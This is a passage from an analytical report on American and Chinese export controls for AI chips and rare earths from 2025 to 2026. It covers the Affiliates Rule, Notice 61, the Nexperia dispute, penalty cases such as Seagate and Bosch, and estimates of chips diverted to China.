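When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule but left it on the books, it probably unintentionally left companies unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to the more powerful AI chips, such as the H100. The test had been in force for all controlled AI chips since November 2023. In January 2025, BIS moved the test for the more powerful ones into the Diffusion Rule's new worldwide license requirement, which it stopped enforcing four months later.

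Suppose a dealer in Singapore wanted to sell H100s to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company. Before 2025, the sale clearly needed a license because of the parent company. After May 2025, the dealer could argue that the only provision requiring a license was one BIS had promised not to enforce. The parent-company test for weaker chips was still in its old place in the regulations, so this argument would have let the dealer sell H100s without a license, but not slower chips.

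BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026. *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) states that the headquarters test predated the Diffusion Rule and had applied all along. BIS's promise not to enforce covered only buyers without a parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. Data center operators acting in good faith could keep using and servicing the chips they already had "until further notice".

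Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* blamed industry-wide confusion and advised companies to review past sales. BIS had pointed to its self-reporting procedure, which the law firm took as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. BIS's reading is more natural, since it had never announced an end to the headquarters test. Still, it left sellers to work this out for a year, while Chinese companies had a strong incentive to buy through subsidiaries in Southeast Asia.

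### Bargains and published tiers

Under a published system, a buyer knows roughly what it can have. An Indian company planning a data center for 2027 could have looked up its limit under the Diffusion Rule, the security standards it had to meet and the documents BIS required. The rule was complicated and a government could change it, but everyone in the same tier had the same terms.

Countries that negotiate individual deals depend on getting the attention of officials in Washington. Saudi Arabia hosted the US president in the week the tiers were rescinded. Israel was by then already discussing stricter controls on its own exports and on Chinese investment in return for easier access to chips. But an Israeli source told Globes that the Americans were preoccupied with China, and another described a hundred countries competing for trade talks that would also cover chips.

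Washington can gain more leverage by bargaining, because it can ask each country for what that country is best able to give. No general rule would have required every second-tier country to match its own data centers with equivalent ones in the United States. Washington can also press for cooperation without offering a formal agreement. Fortune (2025) reported that it asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that Malaysia set up a task force to tighten its rules.

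Washington can demand concessions in exchange for a license only where it requires one. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had needed licenses since 2023, so they had to negotiate. Poland, India, Israel, Switzerland and Malaysia had needed them only under the Diffusion Rule. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, buyers in those five countries could again import as many chips as they could pay for, unless they had a Chinese parent company, and their governments had conceded nothing. The Trump administration had therefore given up most of its leverage over the second tier before it began to negotiate.

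It later tried to get some of this back. In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Freifeld (2026) reported that the department considered requiring foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees for exports of 200,000 chips or more. That would have turned something like the Emirati bargain into a general rule, without the exemption that Biden had given close allies. People who knew the draft thought it quite burdensome, as Commerce had said of Biden's rule. Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason, and a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement within the administration.

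## September 2025 to December 2026: the Affiliates Rule and China's own extraterritorial rules

BIS had to add Huawei's affiliates to the Entity List by name, because a listing covered only the named company and its branches. A subsidiary is legally a separate company, so if Huawei had set up a new one, suppliers could often have sold to it until BIS noticed and listed it.

On 29 September 2025, BIS replaced this approach with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies that listed companies own. Ten days later, the Chinese government issued its own export rules for goods made abroad. Both governments suspended their rules in November 2025. As of December 2026, both suspensions were due to end on 10 January 2027.

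### The 50% test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) extends Entity List restrictions to any foreign company in which listed companies together own at least 50%, directly or through other companies. The bureau took the 50% test from the Treasury Department, which has long used it for financial sanctions.

BIS adds up the stakes of all the listed owners. If they face different restrictions, the strictest apply. A company that the rule restricts because of its owners also counts as a restricted owner of any company it holds a stake in.

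Suppose a Huawei company designated under footnote 1 of the Entity List owns 10% of an electronics firm in Thailand, and a Chinese chipmaker on the list without a footnote designation owns 40%. The Thai firm owns half of a factory in Vietnam, which owns half of a distributor in Mexico. Investors not on the list own the rest of all three businesses.

| Company | Restricted direct owners | Economic share of the two listed companies | Huawei's part of that share |
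|---|---|---|---|
| Thai firm | Huawei company (10%), chipmaker (40%) | 50% | 10% |
| Vietnamese factory | Thai firm (50%) | 25% | 5% |
| Mexican distributor | Vietnamese factory (50%) | 12.5% | 2.5% |

None of the three companies is on the Entity List, but the rule covers them all. It also extends the Entity List versions of the FDPR down the ownership chain, even if only one of the listed owners has a footnote designation. Because of Huawei's 2.5% stake, a Taiwanese foundry would need a US license to sell the Mexican distributor a standard chip. If the chipmaker sold 1% of the Thai firm, the combined stake would fall to 49% and the rule would no longer cover any of the three companies. BIS told sellers to treat a large minority stake as a warning sign, but such a stake does not trigger the license requirement by itself.

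Sellers could no longer rely on checking customers' names against a list. If they knew that a listed company owned part of a customer but did not know how much, they had to determine the share, find an exception or apply for a license. Gibson Dunn's *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls* stressed that exporters were strictly liable, so a seller could violate the rule without knowing it.

BIS expected companies to cope because they already made the same check for Treasury sanctions. Banks and large American exporters do, but a server dealer in Kuala Lumpur is less likely to, because Treasury sanctions mainly bind Americans, while the EAR binds anyone who handles a covered item.

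BIS did not publish a count of the companies affected. WireScreen, which sells data on Chinese businesses, reportedly estimated that the number of restricted Chinese companies would rise from about 1,300 to about 20,000. Yet BIS expected only 170 more license applications a year from the change to the Entity List, and five more from the change to the product rules. If both estimates are roughly right, most sellers would have dropped these customers without applying.

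### China's rare earth rules

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals. Small amounts of two of them, dysprosium and terbium, help magnets stay strong when hot, which makes the two metals important for electric cars, missiles and precision machinery. China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90%, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed export licenses for seven of the 17 metals.

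On 9 October 2025 the Chinese Commerce Ministry extended its controls to foreign companies. The main text is Notice 61, which a Georgetown University research center translated the same day in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). Article 1 requires a foreign company to get a Chinese license before it ships any of the following to a destination outside mainland China:

- certain foreign-made magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1% of the item's value
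- listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, smelting, magnet making or recycling
- listed items made in China

A sputtering target is a piece of metal that a machine knocks atoms off to coat a chip wafer. In CSET's translation, items in the second category must also contain Chinese rare earths, but Mayer Brown (2025) and other law firms interpret the use of Chinese technology as sufficient.

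Suppose a Japanese company builds a $10,000 motor for a Dutch chipmaking machine. If the magnets contain $10 of Chinese dysprosium, the motor reaches the 0.1% threshold, and the company needs permission from Beijing to ship it to the Netherlands. Under the usual American threshold, the controlled content would have to exceed $2,500.

Under Articles 2 and 3, the ministry will in principle refuse certain applications, including those for foreign military users, for companies on China's control lists, for subsidiaries in which these companies hold at least 50%, and for any use that could improve military capabilities.

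Article 4 sets a milder policy for advanced chips. The ministry decides case by case on items for developing or making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, or the equipment and materials for making them. It does the same for items used in research on AI with potential military uses. The chip thresholds resemble those BIS set for Chinese factories in 2022. Finished chips are not on the Chinese list. The notice would have given Beijing influence over TSMC, Samsung and ASML through the parts and materials they buy.

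Article 5 exempts exports for medical emergencies and disaster relief, but the exporter must notify the ministry within ten working days. Article 6 requires applications in Chinese. Article 7 requires each seller to give the next buyer a declaration of the item's Chinese rare earth content. Under Article 8, the license requirement for items made in China applied at once, while the other two license requirements were to start on 1 December.

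A companion notice, number 62, controlled rare earth technology itself. It also barred Chinese citizens and companies from giving substantial help to foreign rare earth projects without a license, according to ChemRadar's *China Imposes a Series of Rare Earth Export Controls*.

Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025) called Notice 61 China's version of the de minimis rule and the FDPR. Together, the two notices contained counterparts to most of the American methods.

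| Basis for control | American rules | China's October 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Content of a foreign item | De minimis rule: controlled American content above 25% of value for most destinations, with lower thresholds in some cases | Listed Chinese rare earths at 0.1% of value or more |
| Technology used to make it | FDPR: specified American technology, software or equipment | Chinese rare earth technology |
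| Ownership | Affiliates Rule: at least 50% owned by listed companies | Refusal in principle for subsidiaries at least 50% owned by listed users |
| Nationality | License for US persons to support advanced Chinese chip factories | License for Chinese citizens and companies to support foreign rare earth projects |

The ministry defended its rules as an "internationally common practice", according to SMM's *The scope of rare earth items subject to this round of controls*. The method was familiar, but 0.1% is an extremely low threshold, and few manufacturers could have traced the origin of so little metal within eight weeks. The ministry would also have had trouble inspecting a motor factory in Osaka, but it could have blocked exports of the metal to that factory, much as Washington can block exports of spare parts to a foundry.

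### Nexperia between two governments

The exchange most visibly hurt carmakers, through the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. Formerly part of Philips, Nexperia makes simple components that cost a few cents each and have little to do with AI. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. BIS added Wingtech to the Entity List in December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

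The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law, the Goods Availability Act, to take power over Nexperia's major decisions. It cited poor governance and a threat to Europe's chip supply. In October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Wingtech's controlling shareholder, as a director of Nexperia and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under independent administration.

Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang as chief executive to get an exemption from the coming rule. The Dutch government denied acting under American pressure and said it feared that Zhang was moving technology and production to China. The threat of American restrictions gave the Dutch another reason to act, even if their own concerns were sufficient.

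On 4 October the Chinese government banned Nexperia's factories in China from exporting their products. Nexperia made most of its wafers in Europe but packaged about 70% of its chips in China. A car can contain hundreds of these chips, and carmakers cannot quickly approve substitutes. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut output in the United States and Canada, and Volkswagen warned of possible stoppages. China began to exempt civilian shipments in November, after its truce with the United States, and the Dutch government suspended its order later that month.

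The company stayed divided. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia in the Chinese city of Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan and the return of its control over the company, and in August the court froze about 2.1 billion yuan of assets. Nexperia sought $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants, accusing them of building a competing supply chain in China, as Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*.

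On 11 November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan. It also barred Wingtech from using a Dongguan ruling to block Nexperia's search for a long-term solution. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million but argues that the order has no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

The officials the Amsterdam court put in charge of Nexperia argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger the company, partly because of export controls in several countries. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese business and a minority stake in the rest. They deny trying to expropriate Wingtech or now preparing to sell a majority stake. Reducing Wingtech's stake below 50% would take Nexperia out of the Affiliates Rule if no other listed company bought in. The rule is suspended,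 but it still gives Nexperia a reason to change its owners.

### The truce and its renewal

Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October 2025 and agreed to suspend their newest measures. China suspended Notice 61 on 7 November, before the provisions on foreign-made goods had taken effect, according to ChemRadar's *Announcement of the Ministry of Commerce 2025 No. 61* (2025). The Affiliates Rule had been in force for six weeks when BIS stayed it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

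In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the stay of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) did not withdraw or revise the rule, and BIS kept the public's comments for later rulemaking.

China extended its own suspension to the same day. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the extension as part of a broader pause in tariffs and trade countermeasures during talks on a lasting deal. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists the six suspended notices, including numbers 61 and 62.

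The truce left other Chinese controls in place. Exporters still need licenses for the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium. China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States remains suspended, now until 27 January, but its ban on dual-use exports to American military users still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

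### The April 2026 regulations

During the truce, the Chinese government also gave itself new powers against foreign companies that obey American rules. In April 2026 it published two sets of regulations, one on foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction and one on supply chains.

Under the first, the Ministry of Justice can declare a foreign measure improper. Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) gives the criteria, which include international law, harm to Chinese interests and whether the foreign state has an appropriate link to the conduct it regulates. The European Community raised the question of such a link in 1982. Article 4 of the regulations also claims authority for China over foreign conduct with an "appropriate nexus" to China. Notice 61 makes it hard for Beijing to argue that the origin of technology is never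 a sufficient link.

Suppose a South Korean memory company refuses to sell high-bandwidth memory to a Chinese chip designer because BIS has not given it a license. The first regulations forbid this only if the ministry has declared the American rule improper. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* noted that the regulations do not name any foreign measure.

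If the ministry had made such a declaration, Chinese law would bar the Korean company from complying with the American rule. Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction* explains the consequences of complying anyway. The chip designer could sue for its losses. The government could order the company to stop complying, and punish disobedience with fines, trade restrictions or limits on leaving China. It could also put the company on a new Malicious Entity List, freeze its Chinese assets and forbid Chinese companies to deal with it.

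Only Chinese citizens and organizations can apply for permission to obey the foreign measure. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) concludes that a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary could apply but its head office apparently could not. The Korean company's Xi'an factory might therefore get a waiver that would not protect the managers in Korea who made the decision.

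The supply chain regulations could affect the company sooner, because they do not require a finding about American law. The Chinese government may investigate foreign companies that break off normal business with Chinese customers contrary to market principles, and may then restrict their trade, investment or travel. Debevoise thinks this could include companies that refuse sales because of foreign export controls. It advises companies to revise contract clauses that explicitly allow termination because of foreign sanctions. Under procedures issued in June 2026, the restrictions can cover even uncontrolled goods and extend to affiliates, according to Huxiu's *商务部发布产业链供应链安全调查办法 建立出口管制双向规制机制* (2026). Chinese exporters now have to check who owns their foreign customers, much as the Affiliates Rule would require American exporters to do.

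The first declaration under the jurisdiction regulations concerned a European subsidy investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech* (2026). In August the ministry made a similar declaration about a European investigation of the online retailer JD.com. In May China also forbade compliance with American sanctions on five Chinese oil refiners, but under older rules.

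*U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 4 December 2026) attacked American chip controls and cited the jurisdiction regulations, but did not mention any declaration against the controls. China has a good reason to hold back, because a toolmaker or memory company forced to choose between Chinese and American law might leave China, and Chinese chipmakers would lose a supplier they still need.

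### A retreat on ownership

The United States retreated on the Affiliates Rule. BIS had called the rule necessary for national security because listed companies could use subsidiaries to evade controls. It suspended the rule six weeks later, although nothing suggests that this risk had passed. In the meantime, China had threatened to restrict rare earths that American carmakers and arms manufacturers could not easily replace. The truce also covered tariffs and other trade disputes, so rare earths were probably not the only reason for the suspension, but China's threat best explains why it came so quickly.

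China won no similar concession on AI chips. The advanced computing FDPR, the headquarters test and the existing Entity List footnotes stayed in force. The United States allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 to China in 2026 but kept its authority to refuse them. A week after China extended its suspension in November, BIS announced new controls on foreign data centers despite the truce.

China also gave up less than it seemed to when it suspended Notice 61. The rule would have been hard to enforce in foreign factories, and China kept the April 2025 licensing system, which lets it slow shipments at its own ports and is probably a more reliable threat.

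Both governments have postponed the larger conflict, but neither can expect its advantage to last indefinitely. In The Asia Business Daily's *A Closer Look at China's Ministry of Commerce Announcements*, the minerals analyst Gracelin Baskaran expected China to keep its influence until countries such as the United States had built their own rare earth supply chains. She saw Notice 62 as an attempt to keep the expertise needed to build them in China. The American producer MP Materials relied on a Chinese company's support when it developed its California mine in 2017. China, meanwhile, is trying to replace American chipmaking technology.

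Until then, each government can threaten to bring back its rule without having to write a new one. The two-month extensions make that threat more immediate than a one-year suspension did. Companies have to decide whether to keep paying for ownership checks and records of rare earth content that neither rule currently requires.

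## 2020 to 2026: enforcement against foreign firms and buyers

Only two large penalties in the public record are based on the FDPR. Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, settled the first case in 2023, and the German engineering group Bosch settled the second in 2026. Most other penalties and prosecutions over chips and chipmaking tools concern goods from the United States, over which American jurisdiction is much harder to dispute.

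### Seagate's hard drives

Only three companies make hard drives. After the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expanded the Huawei rule in August 2020, two of them publicly stopped selling to Huawei, but the third, Seagate, announced it would continue. By the end of September 2021, Seagate and its Singaporean subsidiary had supplied Huawei with 7.4 million foreign-made drives worth about $1.1 billion, according to the bureau's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023). Seagate also gave Huawei more than $1 billion in credit to buy them.

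The drives were ordinary and appeared on no control list. Sussman (2024), in *Seagate's $300M Lesson*, traces the American connection to two kinds of machine in Seagate's foreign factories, both from American suppliers. One coated surfaces and the other detected small defects. The Huawei rule listed the technology behind these machines, though not the machines' own category, so every drive they handled fell under the EAR when Huawei was the buyer.

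Seagate faced a maximum penalty of about $2.2 billion, twice the value of the sales, and settled for $300 million. AnandTech's *Seagate to Pay $300 Million Fine For Supplying Hard Drives to Huawei* reported that the company agreed to pay $15 million a quarter over five years. BIS also required audits and issued a suspended five-year denial order, which would hurt Seagate far more than the fine if it took effect. Because Seagate admitted the conduct, no judge had to decide whether the use of a defect scanner puts a drive made in Thailand under US authority.

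### Bosch's sensors and software

Between September 2020 and September 2024, two German subsidiaries of Bosch sold Huawei foreign-made sensors and software without American licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Robert Bosch GmbH (Bosch) To Pay $36 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) put the sales at $72.4 million. The legal theory was the same as in Seagate's case.

Bosch seems to have misunderstood the rule. Its compliance staff thought the FDPR covered only physical goods, not software, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). According to the Department of Justice's *National Security Division Announces First Declination Under the Department-wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, other companies had pointed out that the rule might apply to their products or equipment, but Bosch kept selling.

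Bosch then reported itself before finishing its own investigation. The Justice Department declined to prosecute but made the company give up its $11.4 million profit. BIS fined it $36.2 million, which Holland & Knight (2026) noted was half the value of the exports. Part of the surrendered profit counts toward that fine. A criminal violation has to be willful, and Bosch maintained that its mistakes were unintentional.

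The European Community protested against American control of this kind of sale in 1982, but in 2026 Bosch, a European company, went to the American authorities voluntarily. Bosch has a lot to lose in the United States, including a chip factory in California.

### TSMC's dies in Huawei's processors

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made the main silicon die in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to a maker of bitcoin-mining machines. According to TSMC's *2024 Annual Report*, the company notified the US and Taiwanese authorities that month and has cooperated with them since.

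TSMC's liability under the August 2020 rule depends on what it knew. Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) reports TSMC's argument that a foundry has limited means of finding out who ends up using its chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that an order from an obscure customer for a die with tens of billions of transistors should have raised suspicion. BIS may also have an easier argument. If the die exceeded the performance threshold for AI chips, TSMC needed a license to send it to any buyer in China, whether or not it knew about Huawei.

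Press reports in April 2025 put TSMC's possible penalty at $1 billion or more. The company had reportedly made about $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, and the law allows a fine of twice their value. BIS had not imposed such a fine by February 2026, when it described a $252 million penalty against another company as its second highest ever. A $1 billion fine would be less than 3% of TSMC's profit for 2024, and the investigation has probably changed the company's behavior more than a fine would.

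### Penalties over American goods

Applied Materials, the American toolmaker, received the $252 million penalty. It had been selling SMIC ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. After BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, Applied shipped partly built machines to its Korean subsidiary, which finished them and sent them to China. Hoodline's *Santa Clara Chip Titan Hit With $252 Million China Export Penalty* (2026) reports 56 shipments worth about $126 million.

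Applied argued that the work in Korea had transformed the machines, borrowing from customs law, under which enough processing gives a product a new country of origin. BIS replied that this is no defense under the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026) therefore treats the case as unlicensed reexports, for which BIS did not need the FDPR. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), Applied paid the legal maximum, and the managers responsible no longer work there.

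SMIC was the customer in almost every chip case that BIS settled in early 2026, according to Kharon, a research company that tracks sanctions. Coastal, a supplier with large sales to SMIC, did not wait for its license.

Cadence, the design software company, agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty and pay about $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold design tools to a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that had been on the Entity List since 2015.

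| Company | Goods | Basis of American authority | Value of sales | Penalty | Penalty as share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | Foreign-made hard drives | FDPR | $1,105 million | $300 million | 27% |
| Bosch | Foreign-made sensors and software | FDPR | $72 million | $36 million | 50% |
| Applied Materials | American machines finished in Korea | American origin | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |
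| Cadence | American design tools | American origin | $45 million | about $140 million | about 310% |

The FDPR cases ended in smaller penalties relative to sales. BIS may prefer to settle for less when a court could reject its legal theory. But four cases are too few to be sure, and they differ in other ways. Bosch reported itself, while staff at Cadence's subsidiary knew who the real customer was.

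### Prosecutions over AI chips

The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 people charged with smuggling chips since President Trump returned to office, in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of goods. In the largest, prosecutors in New York in March 2026 charged three people with ties to the American server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers and that many went on to China. In a Texas case made public in December 2025, a businessman and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

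Both cases are based mainly on goods that were shipped from the United States under false descriptions of the product or its buyer. Prosecutors therefore did not have to defend the FDPR, and some of the suspects, witnesses and records were within reach of American courts. A dealer who buys servers from a factory in Taiwan and ships them through Malaysia is much harder to prosecute, even though the advanced computing FDPR may cover every step.

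The two departments also claimed an "eighteen-fold increase" in penalties compared with the Biden administration, but did not explain how they measured it. The figure can hardly refer to total fines, because Seagate's $300 million penalty dates from Biden's term, and eighteen times that alone would be $5.4 billion.

### Megaspeed

The best test of American authority over a foreign buyer is the still-open case of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that began as the offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). American investigators want to know whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and has hired an American law firm to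 count its chips.

BIS opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and BIS agents inspected its premises with the Singaporean authorities. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation but had announced no charges by mid-November 2026.

BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. One of the six is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba that had a financing arrangement with a Megaspeed affiliate. In the official notice, BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. BIS does not have to prove a violation to list a company, so it can act against a foreign firm long before prosecutors have a case.

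It listed Megaspeed only after news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained about the delay. These were the first additions to the list since October 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of diverted chips. The published figures measure different things, and some of them may overlap.

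| What the figure covers | Method | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 | Researchers' model | 10,000 to several hundred thousand, median 140,000 |
| Nvidia chips that reached China in three months of 2025 | Sales contracts, company filings and interviews | At least $1 billion worth |
| Chips sold to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, May 2025 to May 2026 | One supply chain source | Hundreds of thousands |
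| TSMC dies that Huawei obtained through Sophgo | Officials' and congressional statements | More than 2 million to nearly 3 million |

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist produced the first figure for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its range is wide because they relied on scattered evidence, much of it news reports of individual deals. The second figure, which the Financial Times published in July 2025, is a minimum and covers only the months after Washington restricted the H20.

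The third figure covers chips from the year when sellers could argue that BIS had stopped requiring licenses for Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. It is not an estimate of smuggling, and the chips may still be in Malaysia or elsewhere. Tolomia (2026), in *The U.S. is closing a loophole*, attributes the figure to a single person who spoke to Reuters. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a hawkish think tank, considered the number unclear but noted that orders from Southeast Asia had surged.

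Officials gave CSIS the lower number for the TSMC dies in early 2025, and the House Select Committee on China (2025) gave the higher one. Huawei's newer Ascend 910C needs two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million processors if none were lost in packaging and Huawei could get enough memory. A 910C has roughly four fifths of an H100's TPP. Even if half the dies were wasted, Huawei would have gained the equivalent of about 600,000 H100s, more than four times the median estimate for smuggling in 2024. The largest known leak therefore seems to have come through ordinary orders at a foundry that was trying to comply with the controls.

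### Inspectors abroad

Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal 2026, up from $191 million the year before. This budget funds rule-writing and licensing as well as enforcement. It is roughly 5% of what Megaspeed's affiliates spent on Nvidia hardware. The bureau has about a dozen export control officers abroad, and as recently as 2025 a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

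These officers carry out end-use checks, visits to confirm that the buyer is keeping the goods where it promised and using them as agreed. BIS made about 1,500 such checks worldwide in fiscal 2023. It can't enter a building in another country without the host government's permission. In China, the Commerce Ministry arranges the visits and can delay them indefinitely.

Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's trade. After another 60 days, BIS can move it to the Entity List. China began to allow more visits within weeks, and BIS took some companies off the Unverified List after successful checks. The policy works on companies that buy American goods openly, but a shell company that has already passed on its chips loses little by being listed.

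Even when everyone cooperates, an officer checking a data center can count the servers there that day but can't tell from the racks who is using them over the internet or whether they will still be there next month.

### What host countries do under their own laws

Singapore's government does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it objects to companies that lie to suppliers on its territory. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about who would receive their servers. The case involved servers worth about $390 million, some of which had gone on to Malaysia. Fraud is an ordinary offence under Singaporean law, and the charges do not depend on whether the FDPR is valid. Singapore was still investigating Megaspeed in November 2026.

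Malaysia went further in July 2025, when it began requiring a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of American origin. Companies must also notify the authorities 30 days in advance. Malaysian customs can therefore stop a shipment that BIS would learn about only afterwards. The rule does not cover Chinese companies' use of the chips inside Malaysian data centers, a business the government wants to keep.

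Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025, so Taiwanese suppliers now need a permit from the Taiwanese government to export listed strategic goods to either company. The United Arab Emirates has had a law on trade in sensitive goods since 2021, but its main safeguards for AI chips come from its agreements with the United States and the conditions on G42's licenses.

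These governments, like the partner countries that imposed controls on Russia, have not had to endorse the American legal theory. Each found a basis in its own law for an offense or a permit requirement that serves some of the same purpose. This makes enforcement more practical and less open to legal challenge, but also lets each government decide how thoroughly to investigate.

### Companies as enforcers

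Any company in a chip's supply chain can refuse a sale, and BIS has so few inspectors that it depends on companies to screen one another. BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List 17 months after Nvidia refused to sell to it.

Companies' compliance costs go beyond legal fees. Seagate's two competitors obeyed the Huawei rule while Seagate took a customer worth $1.1 billion. Bosch has had to add compliance staff. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's National Security Division Announces First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) advises American and foreign companies to check whether their staff understand the FDPR.

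TSMC has been much more cautious since the Sophgo affair. In early 2025 it dropped PowerAIR, a Singaporean customer, after an internal review. In November 2026, when BIS tightened its demands on foundries, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers whose chips use processes as old as 16 nanometers. Morales (2026) reported in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* that the pause threatened the supply of chips for phones, televisions and cars. A foundry that can't prove a chip is harmless has good reason to hold it back, even though BIS did not set out to ban such chips.

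Companies can be expected to screen this thoroughly only if they know what the law requires. After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, critics argued that it had also weakened the foundry due diligence rule of January 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren called this an open loophole in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) released in July. The next month, John Moolenaar, a Republican, asked BIS to clarify that the foundry rule still applied, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026).

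### Do large penalties deter?

BIS presented Seagate's fine as a warning to every company that sells to a listed buyer. The head of its enforcement office said violators were "now on notice". A record penalty can influence thousands of companies that BIS will never inspect, and it gives compliance staff an argument against risky sales when a sales manager wants to ship. Bosch's decision to report itself is consistent with this deterrent effect.

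The dates give less support to the idea that fines deter violations. Seagate's competitors stopped selling to Huawei in 2020, before BIS had fined anyone under the new rule. Bosch went on selling to Huawei for 17 months after Seagate's settlement, and TSMC was still making dies for Sophgo in 2024. Bosch misread the law and TSMC maintains that it was deceived, so neither company appears to have weighed the fine and decided to risk it. Larger fines might lead companies to take better advice, but they can't directly deter a seller that doesn't know it is violating the rule.

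Skeptics argue that enforcement reaches only companies with American business to lose, and the companies that have paid fines fit this pattern. Seagate, Applied Materials and Cadence are American, and Bosch has factories in the United States. Sophgo, which ordered the dies, was added to the Entity List in January 2025 but has paid no known fine. A small trading company can close and reopen under another name.

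The skeptics' point matters less than it seems to, because smugglers need suppliers. Almost every advanced AI chip comes from a company that depends on American machines, software or customers, so pressure on a few large sellers limits what thousands of small buyers can get. The Sophgo case showed that this pressure works only when the seller can tell who the buyer is.

Politics also limits enforcement. Reuters reported in June 2026 that the administration had held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. BIS could fine Bosch without endangering the trade truce, but listing DeepSeek might endanger it.

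## November 2026: foreign data centers, remote access and five more countries

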